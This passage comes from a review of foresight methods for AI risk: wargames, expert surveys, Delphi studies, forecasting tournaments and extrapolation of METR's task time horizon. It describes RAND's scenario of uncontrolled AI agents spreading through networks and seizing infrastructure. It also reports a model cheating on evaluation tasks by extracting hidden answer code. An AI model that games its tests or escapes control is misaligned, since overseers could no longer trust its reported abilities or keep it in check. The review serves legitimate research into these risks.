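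Four of the five consultations had time for a second part, in which participants reviewed an incident where a system worked as intended but caused unintended harm, and then considered a malfunction. They wanted rules for suspending the system, investigating it and informing neighbouring states. Buyers in the Global South could be left without a legal remedy against a foreign supplier unless someone had settled who was liable after the sale. Participants also suggested that the software show commanders the expected civilian harm on the main screen.

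Afina concludes more broadly that officials and companies often determine how responsibly a system will be used while they design, test and buy it, well before it is deployed. UNIDIR therefore called for more structured engagement with industry. The exercise gives good reasons for this, but it started with procurement, which made early decisions hard to overlook.

### RAND's AI crises

RAND's exercises start much later, when an AI crisis is already under way. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of artificial general intelligence are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through laws and policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they look for preparations that would help during a crisis.

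Each session lasts two hours, has ten to sixteen participants and requires no preparation. In Robot Insurgency, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading through the world's computer networks. The agents control some robots, drones, and water and power systems, and their motives are unknown.

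RAND ran this scenario four times with different people. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought existing capabilities were insufficient, and that by the second turn it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They asked for three things to be ready beforehand:

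- a team able to analyse AI models rapidly, which might need help from AI companies because most of the expertise is there;
- secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure;
- a detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

The emphasis on identifying the attacker is unsurprising, since the script withheld the attacker's identity until the second turn. The more informative result is that the responses conflict. A government that retaliates against China and then learns that the attack came from a rogue AI may have lost the foreign cooperation it now needs. Participants also realised that officials would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. A government can check now which companies would have to share data, and how fast.

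RAND has since used the format for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises run in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members who had to protect the public after criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by their own government, for large-scale cyberattacks.

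### How far the results can be trusted

Games are useful when people do not yet know which parts of a problem matter. An emergency plan may assign the shutdown of a system to "the relevant authority", and readers may not notice that the responsibility is unclear until two players each expect the other to act. Players also ask for options that do not exist, such as a backup network, and show how they reason with incomplete information and little time. A single game can reveal any of these things, and officials can then check what they learned against real laws, contracts and equipment.

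How often players do something is much weaker evidence. If half of all possible groups would retaliate in a given crisis, four groups in a row would still all retaliate one time in sixteen. Counting participants can overstate the sample size, because people in a group influence one another. The 119 people in Viral Uplift count as only ten observations of what groups decide. Players are also under less pressure than real ministers, since nobody dies or loses an election, and they may take risks they would avoid in office.

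Repeated play helps with small samples. Girven, another of the RAND researchers, reports 52 sessions in about a year, spread over nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people a session and six sessions a scenario. Repetition shows whether one unusual group produced a result, but it cannot correct a bias in the script, such as when players are not told who attacked them and every group therefore wants to find out.

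To find out how much the script affects the outcome, organisers have to change it. In the shipping exercise, they could let staff handle 20 ships a day in some sessions and 50 in others. If ministers declared an emergency either way, the choice of number would matter little. Organisers could slow AI progress in half the sessions of Intelligence Rising to test whether the races depend on its speed. They could also rotate facilitators and give the transcripts to analysts who were not in the room. These changes cost more than repeating the same session, and senior officials have little time.

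Before-and-after questionnaires measure what players learned. As of 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had not yet published their surveys of Intelligence Rising players. A good survey would ask players the same questions before the game, straight afterwards and some months later, and would also put them to a similar group that only read a briefing. Without that second group, nobody could tell whether players learned more than they would have from reading. Even then, a change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. Someone who has spent four hours playing out an AI race may end up thinking a real one is more likely, though the game provided no new evidence about the world.

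### Language models as players

Language models could make games much easier to repeat, because a computer can run one thousands of times overnight. But the results only help predict human decisions if the models choose as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

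The models' behaviour also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or to state the team's actions directly. This changed how aggressive the models' choices were and how many actions they took. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction between the players. Results also differed between models, though each model was fairly consistent from one move to the next.

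Much of the value of a tabletop exercise comes from the argument among participants. A model used in place of experts may pick the same action they would without reproducing their disagreement about who had the authority to take it. Running one model a thousand times also shows that model's tendencies, not the range of views among a thousand officials.

*Human vs. Machine* used models from early 2024 or before, which were far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap may have changed. A newer model could be a better strategist and still a poor stand-in for a tired minister who misreads a briefing. For now, it is safer to have models suggest moves that the human players overlooked, because people can judge a suggestion on its merits whether or not a real official would have thought of it.

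## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A game can show officials that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off a port's software, but not how likely an attack on the port is. Organisers usually have to ask people to estimate that likelihood. The four main ways of asking differ in whether participants hear each other's views and whether the answers can be scored later.

| Design | What participants do | What the organisers learn |
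|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Answer once, on their own | The spread of opinion at one moment |
| Delphi | Answer anonymously over several rounds, with feedback in between | A group estimate, and how far people moved towards it |
| Policy Delphi | Rate how likely and how desirable various policies are, and give reasons | Where people disagree, and why |
| Forecasting tournament | Give probabilities for precisely defined events, often for prizes | Who was most accurate, once the outcomes are known |

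### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Their combined answers gave an even chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

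A smaller group estimated when all occupations, rather than all tasks, could be automated, and their combined date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The smaller group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of practical obstacles. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

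The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents saw probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and filled in years. The other half saw future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and filled in probabilities. On the question about tasks, those who filled in years placed the 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities placed it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The 2047 figure therefore falls between a date around 2040 from one format and a date around 2057 from the other.

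The calculation also affects the later date, 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. That date is 93 years after the survey, and most people who filled in probabilities had considered nothing beyond 50 years, so their contribution to it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

The 13-year shift between the surveys is better evidence than either date, because both surveys used the same wording. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals, but this seems to have made little difference. Between 38 and 51 per cent of its respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

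### A survey on weapons and stability

Security researchers have used surveys to compare technologies that are hard to compare in any other way. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, asked 30 international experts how twelve emerging technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040. The experts also scored each technology's likely effect on three things:

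- arms race stability, meaning that states have little reason to build up their weapons in response to one another;
- crisis stability, meaning that neither side in a crisis has an incentive to strike first;
- humanitarian principles.

Favaro and two colleagues work at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), and the German Foreign Office funds their project. According to IFSH's *New Research Report*, a summary of the study, the experts expected the technologies to have a negative effect on average, and some to be harmful on all three counts. They also expected the three countries to develop along similar lines, which Favaro and colleagues interpret as the start of a technological arms race.

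An algorithm then grouped the technologies by their scores, and technically dissimilar ones ended up together. This could matter to diplomats, who usually negotiate about one kind of weapon at a time. If a missile and a piece of software both shorten the time a government has to decide whether it is under attack, one agreement on warning times might cover both. But the groups depend on the scores of 30 people, and a different panel could have produced different groups.

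Researchers can check in 2040 whether the technologies developed as the experts expected. The scores for stability are much harder to check, because if a crisis in 2035 ends without a war, nobody will be able to measure how much more dangerous a new sensor had made it.

### Delphi and policy Delphi

A Delphi survey would have sent those 30 experts their results and asked them to reconsider their answers. Suppose five experts estimate when an army will first field a particular weapon, and they answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2060. The organisers report the median, 2035, and ask the two people with the most extreme dates to explain them anonymously. The one who said 2060 points out that no existing battery could power the weapon for long enough. After reading this, the others move to later dates, and the second-round estimates range from 2036 to 2050.

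In this case the range narrowed because people learned something. It can also narrow because people dislike being the odd one out, and even anonymous participants can see where the majority is. Organisers should therefore check whether people who changed their answers gave a reason, and not treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for the many policy questions that have no correct answer. Organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree and try to bring out their assumptions. Ojanen and colleagues used one in 2024 to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Of these, 29 took part in at least one round, with 22 answering the first and 19 the second.

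Respondents often did not expect the policies they most wanted. Eighty-six per cent wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Eighty-one per cent thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nobody thought this desirable. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep European regulation up to date, 84 per cent rated money and staff for enforcement as important. Only 61 per cent said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology, although EU officials often rely on such definitions to stop laws from becoming outdated.

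Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding up neighbouring answers on a five-point scale. They report a high consensus, 82 per cent, that it was "neutral to unlikely" that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years. Half of those people chose the neutral answer. Only 46 per cent of all respondents called such restrictions unlikely, including the 5 per cent who chose "very unlikely".

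The study also departed from the usual Delphi procedure. Respondents saw only general findings from the first round and did not revise their answers. Seven of the 19 people in the second round were new. The results therefore show what people disagreed about but not whether arguments changed their minds. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which makes it less surprising that 80 per cent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

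### How to score a forecast

Tournament organisers need questions that have a clear answer by a set date. They usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was completely certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

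In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters had put it at 2.3 per cent. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. By the definition in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished in the top 2 per cent in at least one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

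| Forecasters | Probability | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 0.023² = 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | 0.086² = 0.007 |

Both groups scored much worse than someone who had tossed a coin, but if AI had fallen one medal short, the same forecasts would have scored nearly perfectly. Judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable requires checking their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities.

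One rare event is weak evidence about calibration. If a forecaster correctly gives many separate events a 2.3 per cent chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, and the olympiad could have been that one. The result does favour the experts over the superforecasters, by 8.6 to 2.3 or nearly four to one, but both forecasts could still have been far too low. Checking such small probabilities takes hundreds of questions, because even with 100 independent events that each have a 2.3 per cent chance, there is about a one in ten chance that none of them happens.

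Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also measures how well forecasters distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives average scores from earlier tournaments of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular participants.

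### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organisers merged the groups, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other before everyone forecast again.

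The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from any cause, and Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives those for AI. Catastrophe means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
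|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two sides disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, and prizes for persuasive arguments made little difference. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this lack of persuasion hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory prescribes. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

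Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, still six times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether such systems could and would kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters doubted, for example, that an AI would make the effort to hunt down people in remote places.

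Yet when participants had to divide an extra $10,000 among the major risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, so they presumably believed AI was receiving too little attention relative to the danger.

For dates after 2030, the organisers had to award prizes before the outcomes were known. They used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and scored better the closer they came. The participants who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. This would matter if people who are better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts were also better at predicting the far future, but nobody has shown that they are. Superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters,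 a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

The choice of experts may explain some of the disagreement. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom prioritize extinction risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, as did about a fifth of the superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The experts' medians therefore cannot be taken to represent the views of AI researchers or biologists in general.

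Estimates of small probabilities may also depend on the format in which people are asked to give them. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. The format probably affects trained forecasters less, but even a much smaller effect could considerably change the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

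### How accurate the forecasts were by 2025

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
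|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no questions, the four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

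The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so some of their success with AI may come from a general optimism about technology in their own fields.

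Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat the two simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Those rules do well when many questions concern rare events that do not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

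The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were about 2024 and how worried they were about 2100. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to doubt their expectations of slow progress, but it does not show that the experts were right about extinction.

### Biological risk and a capability that had already arrived

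In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year.

The experts then estimated the risk in 2028 assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year. Over a decade, those annual risks would add up to about 3 per cent and 14 per cent.

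Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match them by April 2025. The survey's hypothetical condition had been met within months, so officials who had planned around the 0.3 per cent figure should have asked the experts whether they now believed the higher figure.

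The higher figure does not necessarily follow, however, because an expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined a system that was also much better at everything else. Passing a written test is also different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a trial of AI help for laboratory novices, and this time the forecasts were too high. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with AI help to complete the core tasks, but 5 per cent did. Superforecasters came closest, with 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 40 per cent.

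The experts' views on safeguards may be more useful to a government because they address a decision ministers have to make. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though that figure is hard to check.

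### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the results from April and May 2026, includes a forecast date for AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a worker in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the worker.

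The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), not an even chance. On the same assumption, they gave a three-quarters chance of AGI by 2065, or about 60 per cent overall, which puts the even chance in the late 2050s.

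These dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's. The project's milestone for 2027 concerns only AI researchers, so AI could reach it well before the panel's milestone. But the project also gives a substantial chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the two groups do disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

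The panel's short-run forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress before the survey closed. One question concerned METR's task time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the increase expected over eight months had come within three weeks.

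Surveying the same people repeatedly also shows how their views change. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

### Questions that can be marked

Forecasters can build a track record only on questions with clear answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that real decisions are rarely so clear-cut. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already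 released the models, though a diplomat might well have thought that the event had happened.

Having the panel judge the outcome, as with AGI, avoids some disputes about wording, but a forecast of the panel's judgement can be mistaken for a forecast of the outcome itself. A prediction that 30 per cent of the panel will say progress was rapid is different from a 30 per cent chance that progress will be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in its first report on the panel and corrected the error after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

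The larger problem is that nobody has a scored record of forecasting events many decades ahead, or events that have never happened. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that closed within about two years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that score short-run forecasts strictly and use those scores to advance debates about the long run. Organisers would look for near-term events whose outcomes should depend on who is right about the distant ones.

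Such proxy questions are useful only if the two sides expect different answers. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes could hardly show which group was right about 2100. More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030, and some may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

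Conditional questions, which Sarma and colleagues recommend, can make a distant forecast more useful, though no easier to score. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted them with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted the pace of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. The standing panel has since used them to forecast catastrophes, and its median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. A government unsure how fast AI will progress can still use such forecasts to see how much more it should worry if progress is rapid.

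Only one of those conditions can occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. The difference between 2 and 10 per cent also does not measure what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because rapid progress might come with an arms race or careless companies, which could account for some of the extra risk. To estimate the effect of a policy, organisers have to name the policy in the condition, as the biological risk study did with screening orders for synthetic DNA.

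## Extending measured trends in AI capability

In the tournament of 2022, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Trend extrapolation applies that rule with more care:

1. Choose a measure that someone has recorded in the same way for several years.
2. Fit a curve to the past values.
3. Extend the curve to the date of interest.
4. State the error, which comes from noise in the measurements, from other curves that fit about as well, and from the chance that the trend will break.

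Choosing a measure is hard for AI because most tests run from 0 to 100 per cent. A model that scores 95 has almost no room to improve its score, and a straight line through past scores soon passes 100. METR avoids this ceiling by measuring capability in human working time.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

An AI system's task time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts,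 so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then try each task six times.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, T is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of T at which p is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour one.

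A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who already knew the code would have been quicker.

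A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In METR data compiled by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, recent models' horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50 per cent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro (12 hours against 6.4), but a shorter one at 80 per cent (70 minutes against 90). The margins of error overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain at either rate. The 80 per cent figure is more useful to a manager deciding how much work to leave unchecked.

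### From a doubling time to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon follows

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour. Over 21 months it doubles three times if d is seven months, and reaches 8 hours. If d is four months it doubles 5.25 times and reaches about 38 hours. After another 21 months, the two forecasts are 64 hours and about 1,450.

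METR's estimates of d have fallen since the first one.

| Estimate | Doubling time | What one hour becomes in 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 8 hours |
| January 2026, more long tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours |
| Later in 2026, models since 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 31 hours (17 to 71) |
| November 2026, new set of tasks | About 3.6 months | 57 hours |

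The second figure comes from METR (2026) and the third from Metavert. The last, a doubling time of 3.6 months, comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this figure, along with the finding that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The previous estimate's range, 3.4 to 5.2 months, includes the new figure, so the change is weak evidence that progress sped up again.

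The evidence that the doubling time has been shorter than the original seven months is much stronger. METR published a time horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Nineteen months later, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of 12 hours, and a four-month doubling time would have given 49 hours, which is longer than a working week of about 40 hours.

Even a careful forecast can look wrong within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 by year-end. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By 5 March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities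 (again)*, 2026).

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same, because the error changes only H₀. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by recalculating the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were far less certain, since a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

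An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical specialist, and real growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened without more data from METR.

A tenfold increase in how long tasks take people can make them much harder for AI or only slightly harder, depending on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through that easy range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain part of the acceleration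 in time horizons in those years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, a steep curve is poor evidence that AI is improving "exponentially" in any deeper sense, though people can still use the curve to predict the next measurement.

The measurements have also become less reliable as models have improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above that length are unreliable. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) found a mistake in its modelling, and correcting it cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent.

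Models then began to cheat on the test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, extracted hidden source code that contained a task's expected answer. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At a doubling time of four months, an increase from 11 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

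Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which is calibrated on tasks that people have completed and then infers how long a task would take a person from how well AI models do on it. For tasks longer than any used in the calibration, the inferred times would themselves be extrapolations.

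### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so that harder ones can measure progress after models reach the top of older ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve for each test that relates a model's index value to its expected score. Results from models that took both older and harder tests place those tests on one scale.

The best index value rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, above the trend and five points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

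Revisions can explain part of such a gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and Epoch AI later listed both two or three points higher. A single number also hides large differences between fields. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

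One record above the trend does not show whether progress has jumped once or sped up permanently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that moved the AI 2027 team's dates, found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the old rate was 14 points a year, scores would rise 28 points over the next year at the doubled rate and about 23 at dprkay's. Several more models would have to come out before the data could show which explanation is right.

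### Tests that models overtake

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. It tests whether an AI system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent, so there was no trend to extend. In November, the foundation verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, which left little more for the test to measure.

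MindStudio explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This is arguably fair if the product people use does the same, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of older models. One model's two scores differ by nearly 30 points, so anyone drawing a trend line has to keep the setup constant.

Scores on other tests have also risen sharply. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Anthropic's best model scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, and its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

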